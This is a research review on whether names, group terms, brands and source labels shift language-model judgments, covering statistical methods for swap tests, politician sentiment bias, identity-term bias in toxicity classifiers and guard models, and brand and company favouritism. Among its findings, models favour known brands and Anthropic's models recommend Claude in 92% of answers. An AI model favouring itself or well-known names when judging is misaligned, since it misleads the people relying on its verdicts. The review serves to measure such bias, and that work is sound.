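The part in square brackets is the sum of the two names' noise floors, so half of it is their average. The name's real effect contributes only its square. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time under one name and 90% under the other. The noise floors are 32% and 18%, which average 25%, and the effect of 10 percentage points adds just 1 point, for a flip rate of 26%. A tester who measured only the first name's floor would expect a flip rate of 32% from noise alone, and would see fewer flips than that.

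The direction of the flips is more informative. In 200 such texts, about 36 verdicts would change from "no" to "yes" and 16 from "yes" to "no". If the name had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, works with one run per name for each text, but it can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different texts.

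The floor must also come from runs that vary in the same way as the swap. Some models accept a seed, a number that determines their random choices, so two runs with the same seed share some of their noise. In Young and Matthews's experiment, changing only the seed changed 16.0% of the opioid decisions of Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. That floor should be compared with the 18.9% that changed when both the name and the seed were different. Changing the name but keeping the seed changed only 8.6%, which can make the name's effect look smaller than the noise.

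Basu and Chakraborty used another control, replacing random words instead of names. For each text, they made 20 random replacements and counted a win if the targeted swap changed the verdict more often than the random ones did on average. They treat a win rate above 55% as evidence that the targeted feature matters. But a swap that doesn't change the verdict cannot win, so the win rate as they define it can never exceed the flip rate. Even the credential swaps in finance, with a flip rate of 22.6%, could not reach 55%. The threshold would make sense if they counted only the texts whose verdict had changed.

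Lowering the temperature is not a general solution. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it eliminated disagreement in three of four models running on their own computer, but verdicts from a model on a company's servers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Lowering the temperature also changes what the test measures, because at temperature 0 a judge always gives its more probable answer. If a name moves the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%, the verdict flips every time, whereas a move from 60% to 90% has no visible effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The test should use the settings that the judge will have in practice.

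### How many texts and how many repetitions?

Running each text several times reduces the noise between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of texts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise, respectively. Comparing two names in the same text reduces data noise because it cancels out differences in quality between texts. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest statistically significant difference between two models falls from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4 when the analysis compares them question by question and averages repeated answers.

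Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest real difference that a test has a good chance of finding. It also concerns two models, but it works equally well for two names. With $n$ texts and $K$ runs of each version,

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_1^2/K + \sigma_2^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances between repeated runs under each name, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the swap effect across texts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 percentage points to about 7.5. More runs could not lower it below 6.6, because they don't reduce $\omega^2$.

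Popov chose the number of repetitions from a pilot with a free model, whose repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.536 points out of 10. To have a 90% chance of finding a difference of 0.1 between two filenames, a tester needs about

$$\frac{2 \times 0.536^2 \times (1.96 + 1.28)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 600$$

scores per filename, or 151 for each of Popov's four texts. Popov made 152. The judges turned out to be steadier than the pilot model, so the test could detect differences between "Chen" and "Sergey" of only 0.02 to 0.06 points.

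That calculation leaves out $\omega^2$, so it shows only whether the label matters for those four texts. Gemini 4 Argon scored them an average of 0.05 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but it scored one text 0.24 higher and another 0.35 lower. The effect had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across the four texts. If it varies as much across other texts, and the noise is the same as in Popov's pilot, Miller's formula shows what a tester could do with the same 608 runs per name.

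| Texts | Runs per text | Minimum detectable average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 152 | 0.36 |
| 38 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 152 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 608 | 1 | 0.09 |

The figure for four texts is optimistic, since the formula assumes a larger sample. Moving from 152 texts to 608 gains very little and leaves no repeated runs, which a tester needs to tell an effect that differs between texts from ordinary noise. About 150 texts with four runs each would be sensible here. A tester who cares about one text, such as a disputed essay, should instead repeat that text many times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that 28% of its questions were so unstable that they needed at least 15 trials for a reliable verdict.

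Too few texts can make a statistically significant result impossible. One part of Young and Matthews's experiment used six medical cases. Even if changing the patient's identity had moved the pain score in the same direction in all six, their test would have given a p-value of 0.031, and correcting for the seven identities they compared with white men would have raised it to about 0.22. They therefore relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

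When a tester tries many names, some differences will look significant by chance, so it is important to correct for the number of comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger experiment. Of these, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after the correction.

### What a null result shows

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test, in which the tester decides in advance how large an effect would matter, then checks that the plausible range of the result lies within that limit. In the 50 cases, Young and Matthews could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than half a point for every identity and model, and larger than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. In their first experiment, with six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20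 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. They describe that result as no detected difference, "not proof of none".

A null result also means little if the name had no chance to affect the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, so each patient and their counterparts got the same score. The researchers removed the ratings before the main test. In the second experiment, more than half of the model configurations tested on the 50 cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room to offer one to any other group more often.

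Finally, a null result applies only to the names, texts, model and question format in the test. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction. Whether the model rated the applications or ranked them made about as much difference as the names did. If a company tests its AI judge by asking for scores, a null result doesn't show that names won't affect the judge's decisions when the company uses it to choose between two candidates.

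## Do named people and groups change judgments of tone and safety?

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* tested how swapping politicians' names within the same sentences changes the sentiment that models assign. Seven language models labelled 450 sentences from European news articles as negative, neutral or positive towards each of 1,319 politicians. The experiment was run in six languages and produced nearly 25 million answers, enough to show which names receive more favourable labels and which receive less favourable ones.

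### Politicians' names and sentiment

On average, the models gave the same sentences more positive labels when the sentences named a politician from the left, centre-left or centre, and more negative labels when they named one from the right or far right. A newspaper that used one of these models to compare its coverage of two candidates would also be measuring the model's associations with the candidates' names.

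The largest effects were negative. The average was −0.55 for Heinrich Himmler, −0.36 for Nick Griffin, a former leader of the far-right British National Party, −0.28 for Marine Le Pen and −0.23 for Donald Trump. The largest positive effects were much smaller, at +0.13 for John F. Kennedy and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern. Hitler's average was −0.81. If the labels are scored as −1, 0 and +1, that means the models labelled at least 81% of the sentences about him negative, although only a third of the original sentences were negative.

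One of the prompt's nine worked examples labelled a sentence about Marine Le Pen as negative. That could have lowered her average score, but it would not explain Griffin's.

The experiment tested a small and a large model from each of two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama 3. In both families, the larger model had the stronger political bias, even though larger models were better at the task overall. In Arabic, for example, the small Llama model showed no significant penalty for far-right politicians, but the large one did. The researchers suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. That fits how models learn to associate names with praise or scandal, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

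The bias was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, possibly because Western media often mention most of the politicians, so the models may have learned less about them from text in the other three languages. The exception was Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, which also showed clear bias in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The researchers point out that its training relied heavily on text translated from languages such as English. The translated text may have kept the associations found in the original.

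Politics seems to matter more here than gender or nationality, because most of the differences between political groups disappeared when the researchers replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same gender and nationality. Names of political allies also received similar labels sentence by sentence, with a similarity of 0.90 for Joe Biden and Kamala Harris (1 would mean the same pattern). Part of that similarity is automatic because both names went into the same sentences. The names also fell into two blocks, roughly politicians from liberal democracies and politicians with authoritarian associations, and this grouping is more informative.

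All seven models came out before 2025, and the researchers expect the results to change as training data and politics change. No comparable test of politicians' names seems to exist for models from 2026. The newer evidence is mostly about words for groups, and about safety instead of sentiment.

### How words for groups came to raise toxicity scores

Early toxicity classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". In 2018, Dixon and colleagues linked this to training data in which such words were more common in toxic comments than in others.

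Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, studied about 400,000 comments from Civil Comments, a discussion platform. About 15% of the comments that mentioned an identity, such as a religion or sexual orientation, were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. This means the odds of toxicity were 2.4 times as high when a comment mentioned an identity. A classifier that multiplied the odds by 2.4 because of the word "gay" would raise a comment's estimated chance of being toxic from 30% to 51%, enough to flag it at a threshold of 50%. The classifiers that Reichert and colleagues trained on these comments flagged harmless comments that mentioned an identity two to three times as often as other harmless comments.

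Such scores can also affect what other models learn. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to filter a language model's training data. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model wrote less toxic text, according to both human raters and Perspective. But 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

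After strong filtering, human raters judged that most of the outputs the classifier scored highest were harmless. The filter had removed much of the real abuse, so the classifier's mistakes made up a larger share of what it still flagged. The classifier's bias also affected the language model, which after filtering was worse at predicting text about female actors than text about male actors. An unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well.

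### Audits of commercial moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services that websites can use to screen comments: Perspective and those from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024.

The first test compared error rates on comments that people had already labelled. On ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about groups, Google's service wrongly flagged as many as 99% of the harmless statements about some groups. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

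The statements about each group were different, so error rates like these do not show that the word for the group caused the mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also made about 35,000 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one named a dominant group and the other a marginalised one. The word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. The effects were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. Words for Latino people usually lowered the score slightly compared with "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias of the five.

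The two methods gave different results for Google's service on statements about Muslims. It often flagged harmless ones, but swapping in the word "Muslim" did not raise its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested three of the same services and one other, and got the opposite ranking. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps between groups, and Google's the smallest. All four services had their largest gaps for sexual orientation.

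The likely explanation is that Achara and Chhabra used real comments and compared how often each service flagged those about different groups. If the collection contained more abuse about gay people than about straight people, an accurate service would show a gap. Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this by also comparing comments that another model had rated as equally favourable to the group mentioned, and OpenAI still had the larger gaps. But a low score on this kind of measure can also mean that a service flags a large share of all comments, as Google's did, because a model that flags nearly everything has little room to treat groups differently. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found an extreme case in Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items.

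### Guard models and newer language models

A guard model checks users' requests to a chatbot, the chatbot's answers, or both, and flags unsafe ones. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came with a research benchmark. They gave each model thousands of sentences from the web that mentioned people of different genders and regions. The table shows the share each model flagged. The last row is for a simple list of sexual words that developers have used to filter training data.

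| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |
| List of sexual words | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |

All the rates are high because this part of the audit used only sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged. The word list, which checks for sexual vocabulary regardless of context, flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. The sentences about women must therefore have contained listed words more often. The groups may differ because the guard models reacted to those words instead of to the mention of women.

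The most striking result has the same problem. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined. But the word list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so nearly all of them contained sexual vocabulary. Without changing the nationality while keeping the rest of each sentence the same, we can't tell how much the nationality contributed.

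Stranisci and colleagues also showed two linguistics students 500 of the sentences and asked which they would remove. The students would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not a general false-alarm rate. The students also weighed the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, whereas a guard model applies its developer's list of unsafe categories.

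Hu compared four guard models with general-purpose language models on the same items. The guards raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content outside their documented coverage. Hu does not report results by group. Few studies have tested current guard models by swapping one group for another in the same text, and even fewer have swapped named individuals. It is therefore unclear whether a current guard model would treat an insult to one politician differently from the same insult to another.

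In the closest recent test, Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) asked four general-purpose models in September 2026 whether statements were hateful. The statements came from 421 templates in HateCheck, a public test suite. Each template had seven versions, about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the templates, 325 were hateful whichever group they named, and 96 were harmless.

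All four models got more than 95% of the suite right, with hateful and harmless statements weighted equally. But two of them missed hateful statements about women far more often than the same statements about other groups.

| Model | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Extra misses for women, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 |
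| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | No clear difference |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, or about 10% of the 325 templates, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other six groups. One of the 32 was "I really can't stand women like you."

The smallest figures in the table could be noise, even though the test ran at temperature 0. Noise would not explain Hy4's result, because random errors would affect all seven groups.

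Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. In 22 of 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but described the same words about at least one other group as an attack on a protected group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The pattern suggests where to look for the fault, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

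The word "women" made Hy4 less likely to flag a hateful comment, whereas a word like "gay" made the early classifiers more likely to flag a harmless one. Wang and Song found few differences between groups in false alarms when the wording was the same. Most of the apparent differences in the full suite came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which the suite includes for only some groups.

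### When the group should affect the verdict

In the Civil Comments data, comments that mentioned an identity were more likely to be toxic, so a developer could defend some of these differences as a use of real information about harm. A classifier that is poor at reading the rest of a comment can reduce its total errors by using that correlation, but it then becomes more likely to misjudge harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. The better a classifier reads the text, the less it gains from the correlation, since the words "I am a gay man" are enough to show that the comment is not abuse.

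The defence is stronger when it concerns the harm a statement does. An insult can do more damage to people who already face threats or violence. Rules against hate speech also protect some groups and not others, so replacing "Muslims" with "plumbers" should change whether a statement is judged to be hate speech. Even between two protected groups, a swap can change the meaning. The claim that Jewish people secretly control the banks repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, but the same claim about disabled people has no such history.

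These points could justify different severity scores for hateful statements, but not higher scores for harmless sentences, where Hartmann and colleagues found the larger effects. They also don't excuse Hy4's misses, because the definition includes women as a protected group and HateCheck counts every version of those statements as hateful.

A fair comparison would therefore use the same wording for each group, apply a written policy that covers all of them, and use the same threshold throughout. It would report false alarms on harmless statements separately from misses on hateful ones, because a model that is too strict with a group's harmless comments and too lenient with attacks on it could appear unbiased on average. The terms for the groups should also be of the same kind. Hartmann and colleagues got very different results for "gay" and the broader LGBTQ+ label, so comparing "gay" with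 "heterosexual people" would mix a difference between groups with a difference between terms.

Existing collections of comments often contain too few harmless sentences that mention groups for such a test. In HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and ordinary posts, people had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences containing the neutral group words that Hartmann and colleagues used. Testers may have to write harmless sentences themselves or collect them from places where people talk about their own lives.

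Some statements cannot be swapped at all. A reclaimed slur for gay people has no equivalent for immigrants. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a method that can compare different comments about different groups. It treats each rating as the result of several separate influences:

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a rater chooses answer $k$, where higher answers mean more hateful, and $p_{k-1}$ is the probability of the answer just below it. $\theta$ is the comment's hatefulness, and $\delta$ is how hateful a comment has to be for raters to agree with a particular question, such as whether it dehumanises someone. $\alpha$ is the rater's own threshold, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach answer $k$. Sachdeva and Boudol took $\theta$ and $\delta$ from human ratings, then checked whether each model's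 threshold changed with the group a comment targeted.

The comparison covered nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and used 5,990 comments for which most human raters had agreed on the target. The models' sensitivity to the target's identity differed systematically from people's. However, the comparison is only as neutral as the human ratings. If people underrate how hateful abuse of women is, the hatefulness scores for those comments will be too low, and a model that makes the same mistake will appear to treat women like everyone else.

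## Do brand and company names change judgments of quality?

Products are useful for testing how much a name counts against other evidence, because a tester can set the price and rating as well as the brand. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, did this with skincare. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten products, such as moisturisers, and asked which one they would recommend to a young man with oily skin. One product had a real brand, such as CeraVe. The other nine had invented brands, such as "HydraSync Therapy", and the researchers had checked that the models didn't know them. All ten had the same active ingredient, price, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000).

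The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, while a model that ignored names would recommend it about 10% of the time. Chu and Hou got the same result with USB-C cables and AA batteries, where the real brands were Anker and Duracell.

### A name that decides ties

Chu and Hou then compared the real brand with one invented brand at a time. When the two products were otherwise identical, the invented brand won about 5% of the time. An extra 0.1 stars raised its win rate to 64%, and doubling its number of reviews raised it to 80%. They estimate that a 0.075-star advantage would let the invented brand win half the time.

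That estimate averages three models with very different results. With the extra 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Even with larger rating advantages, it never won more than 42.5% of the time with Claude, so no advantage tested was enough to win half the time. Claude did respond to clear differences in quality, though. When the invented product had clearly better specifications, the three models combined chose the real brand in only 21 cases, or 3%. Even if all 21 were Claude's, it chose the better product about nine times out of ten.

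In the last of these tests, Chu and Hou varied a product's quality, list position and brand across about 14,400 trials. Quality explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Brand mattered in some cases, as the average ranks out of ten show.

| Quality of the product | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

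A model can choose the known brand every time in one test even if brand explains only 1.2% of the variation in rank in another. For example, a judge might rank products by rating and consider the brand only when ratings are equal. The known brand would always win if all the ratings were equal, but brand would explain none of the variation in rank if they all differed. The percentage therefore depends on how many close comparisons the tester includes. In the table, the name raises a product about four places at medium quality and almost none at low or high quality. Brand would have explained much more of the variation if the test had included only medium-quality products.

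The 1.2% is therefore a poor guide to shops where most products are alike. If many moisturisers have nearly the same ingredients and ratings, many comparisons will be close, and the same brand will tend to win them. A chatbot that recommends a single product also leaves out the runner-up, even when the margin is narrow.

Another experiment supports this account. Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal but added a made-up claim to the invented brand's description, saying that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial had confirmed its effect. The models then recommended the invented brand 73% of the time. But when all nine invented brands in a list made such claims, the claims no longer distinguished one product from another, so the models went back to relying on the name and recommended the real brand 94% of the time.

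All the competitors were invented, so the models may have trusted the famous name or distrusted the unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue that distrust isn't the explanation, partly because such a small advantage was enough to overcome it, but that shows only that any distrust was weak. Their finding that Anker was harder to beat than Duracell is better evidence that something about the known brand matters. Separating the two explanations would require testing a less famous real brand.

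### Putting another name on a product page

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) included such a brand in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They used 24 shopping questions in Italian about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. For each question, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 read the full text of five real product pages and ranked them, without searching the web.

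The researchers kept four of the pages the same throughout. On the fifth, they replaced the brand, the product name, the web address and any other names belonging to the brand, and left every other word as it was. They chose a page that normally ranked near the middle so that it could move up or down.

| Names on the page | Average rank out of five |
|---|---|
| Its own brand and product | 3.21 |
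| Its own brand, invented product | 3.35 |
| A better-known real brand, invented product | 3.41 |
| A less-known real brand, invented product | 3.46 |
| Invented brand and product | 3.65 |

The page ranked 0.44 places lower with an invented brand and product. The drop ranged from 0.24 places with DeepSeek to 0.57 with GPT-5.5. For comparison, moving the page from first to last in the prompt lowered its rank by 0.27 places.

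The less-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one. The better-known brand had at least four times as many Google searches as the less-known one but ranked only 0.05 places higher, which could easily be chance. A brand's fame therefore seems to matter less than whether the model recognises it at all. Ferrando and colleagues found internal features for familiar names in older models, which would fit this result, though nobody has shown that those features affect product rankings.

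A page may also lose places because its text doesn't match the brand on it, as when a description of one company's running shoe carries a rival's name. Monaco and colleagues estimate this penalty at 0.08 places, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.20, so there may be no penalty. Replacing only the product name with an invented one, while keeping the page's own brand, lowered pages by 0.14 places. The loss was 0.24 places on pages whose brand the models could often guess with all the names removed, and 0.03 on the rest. Perhaps the models recognised the product and treated the unfamiliar name as an error.

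Rewriting the page made almost no difference. The researchers tried a clearer structure, smoother prose and a more authoritative tone, while keeping every fact. On average the page gained 0.02 places, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.05. The marketing text in Chu and Hou's experiment worked much better because it added a claim, though a false one. In both experiments, the models responded far more to a page's claims than to the quality of its writing.

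### Why the two effects differ in size

At medium quality, the name moved a product by 4.1 of a possible nine places (46%) in Chu and Hou's test. It moved the page by 0.44 of a possible four places (11%) in Monaco and colleagues' experiment.

The most likely reason is that the models had more information besides the name in one study than in the other. Chu and Hou's entries were short and could be identical except for the name. Monaco and colleagues used whole pages about different products, so one travel policy might cover cancellations that another excluded. Five such pages are almost never equally good, so the name has less effect on the choice.

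But the facts on those pages are also harder to compare, because the researchers had removed the customer reviews and there was no common score like a star rating. A model that can't tell which policy is better may rely on the name instead, which could explain why the effect did not disappear.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the text. They used different models, and Monaco and colleagues did not test Claude, whose choices were the hardest to change in Chu and Hou's experiment. The skincare lists included one known brand and nine unknown ones, whereas the other experiment compared an invented brand with four real ones. Chu and Hou also chose brands that the models already listed among their top five when asked in English. A direct test would give one model five copies of the same page under different names, then make the pages differ step by step.

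Some evidence from outside shopping supports the tiebreaker account. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, asked Claude to choose the 20 best drug targets from 100 genes using only the measurements supplied, once with the genes' names and once with codes. The two lists shared 90% of their choices for a leukaemia in which the measurements clearly separated the genes, and 75% for a brain cancer with weaker data. Each version ran only once per cancer, so part of the difference may be noise.

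### Being mentioned and being chosen

Monaco and colleagues also audited the common case in which someone asks a chatbot for a product without supplying any facts. In October 2026, they collected 19,200 answers to 80 shopping questions from three of their four models. They measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for it on Google. With web search on, the models mentioned brands in the most popular fifth, and cited their websites, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

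Popular brands had about the same advantage when the models could search the web as when they relied on memory. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.89 more answers out of 100 with web search and 0.87 more without it. One reason may be that GPT-5.5 sometimes included brand names in its first search, before it had read any results. In travel, it did so for 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular. Describing the buyer reduced the advantage slightly, from 0.98 with no description to 0.80 for a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible.

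The audit can't show that the models were wrong, since popular brands may be better or easier to buy. Other research also casts doubt on whether models favour popular brands. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models often left out large, established brands, and that popularity mattered in some product categories but not others.

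*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Asked to name a running shoe brand, models usually say Nike, but asked to recommend one, they usually say Brooks. Across 102 models, the brand they usually chose differed from the brand they usually named in 26 of 42 categories. When models listed recommendations and then picked one, the list included the brand they usually name 83% of the time, but they picked it only 31% of the time. Popularity may therefore do more to get a brand onto the list than to get it picked.

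Parikh also compared successive stages in the training of three open models. Their preference for the recommended brand over the market leader rose by 11 to 24 percentage points when developers trained them on which of two answers is better. The training examples hardly mentioned the brands, so the models probably learned a more general preference. Other preferences are easier to explain, such as that of Anthropic's models, which recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

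### Company names in financial texts

In finance, researchers have measured how a company's name changes a model's reading of the same text. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, had seven models rate Japanese earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with and without the company's name in the instructions. They defined the company-specific bias as

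$$\beta = s_{\text{with name}} - s_{\text{without name}}$$

A report that scores 4 with the name and 3 without it has a bias of +1. Nakagawa and colleagues say that about 10% to 20% of scores changed, but their own counts range from 3% for Qwen2-7B, which gave few valid answers, to 33% for GPT-3.5. Nearly all the changes were one point. The direction depended on the model. Adding the name raised 13% of GPT-4o's scores and lowered 5%, while it raised 3% of Claude 3 Haiku's and lowered 16%.

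Like score sensitivity, this measure can't separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of adding any name. The latter could explain why one model's scores mostly rose and another's mostly fell. Nakagawa and colleagues also don't report how often scores changed when they repeated the same prompt, so some of the changes may be noise.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoided the first problem by comparing companies with one another. They put 1,200 company names into the same sentences and tested 16 open-weight models. Each sentence was meant to settle the answer by itself. One, for example, describes customers complaining of repeated defects in a company's main products, and asks the model to rate the products' quality. If $s$ is a company's score in a sentence, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard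 deviation of all the companies' scores in that sentence, the company's bias is

$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Averaged over all the sentences, Google had the highest bias, at +0.82, and Venezuela's state oil company PDVSA had the lowest, at −0.59. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, was at −0.28. These figures are in standard deviations, so they show which companies benefit but not how much their ratings change. If the scores for a sentence had a standard deviation of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, Google's advantage would be only about 0.04 points.

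The effects also depended on the question. Financial firms scored above average for product quality but below average when the models judged how serious a regulatory violation was. Agricultural firms showed the opposite pattern. The models therefore seem to apply specific associations with an industry rather than a general preference for it.

Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that better models are less biased, but Elbouanani and colleagues found stronger effects in larger models, as did the earlier experiment with politicians' names. Neither experiment covers the strongest models of late 2026. Some analysts already take precautions. For example, *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) masks the company's name before a model scores an analyst's report.

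### Is a brand's reputation evidence of quality?

Judging a product by its brand is most justified when buyers can't assess the product before paying for it. Buyers can't learn much from a face cream's label about how well the cream works, but the brand's record reflects the experience of many earlier customers. A company with a reputation to lose also has a reason to maintain quality. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers.

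They nevertheless judge models by a different standard, "equal rank at equal content", which means that models should rank two pages equally if they state the same facts. Otherwise a new company can rank below an established rival that offers the same product, and it can't fix this by improving its page. A model also has no direct way to tell a brand founded after its training from one that doesn't exist.

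As with the washing machines, a reputation should lose weight as other evidence builds up, and a calculation can show how quickly. Suppose that the true quality of a known brand's products averages 4.4 stars and that of unknown brands' products averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. Suppose also that individual reviews differ from a product's true quality with a standard deviation of one star. If two products have the same average rating from $n$ honest reviews each, the best estimate is that the known brand's product is better by

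$$0.4 \times \frac{1/0.3^2}{1/0.3^2 + n}$$

stars.

| Reviews per product | Fair advantage for the known brand, in stars |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.009 |
| 5,000 | 0.0009 |

On these assumptions, the 0.075-star advantage that Chu and Hou measured would be about right for products with 50 reviews, but it is more than 80 times too large for their products, which had 5,000. There are good reasons to give reputation more weight than the table does, since sellers can buy fake reviews and early reviews don't show how safe or durable a product is. Chu and Hou could test whether the models reason this way by changing the number of reviews for both products at once. If the name matters as much at 5,000 reviews as at 50, the models are not using it as evidence in this sense.

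The same calculation makes the 670 wins look less irrational, because a buyer choosing between two otherwise equal products should always pick the one that is even 0.0009 stars better. But this harms the other sellers, who never win a tie. A shopping site could avoid most of this harm by choosing at random among tied products, with almost no loss to buyers.

Reputation is a reasonable guide when someone asks an open question such as which running shoe to buy, or when a product has few reviews and its quality shows only after months of use. But if the facts are the same, a name should not change how a model rates the tone of an earnings report or the quality described in a customer review, or how it ranks shares by a fixed set of figures. When Cuccarese had Claude rank the shares of about 500 large American companies this way, revealing their stock tickers changed about 7 of the top 20, even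 though Claude was told to use only the data. Cuccarese's rule of thumb is to hide names from a model whenever one would hide them from a human analyst doing the same job.

Elbouanani and colleagues' financial tasks are harder to classify, because the researchers concede that some of the differences they found may reflect knowledge of the world. A delay may really be a worse sign at a company that is already short of money. The prompt should ask for the company's risk if the model is meant to use such knowledge, and otherwise for the risk described in the text.

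Models sometimes use a name to guess a fact they could look up. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes a shopping agent that had to find children's clothes for under $50. Neither search result showed a price, and the agent chose Walmart's listing over eBay's because of "typical Walmart pricing". That is a sensible guess based on the retailer's reputation, but an agent that can open both pages should check the prices instead.

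## Does a source label change whether a claim is judged true?

People reading about a war or a vaccine often can't check a claim themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested how much the stated author affects a model's agreement with a text. They used four models from late 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements of what it considered the right position on each of 24 topics, for 4,800 statements in all.

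Every model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once with no source and once under each of nine source labels. Each label attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

Without a source label, average agreement was above 90% no matter which model wrote the statements or which model rated them, so a label could lower the scores much more than it could raise them.

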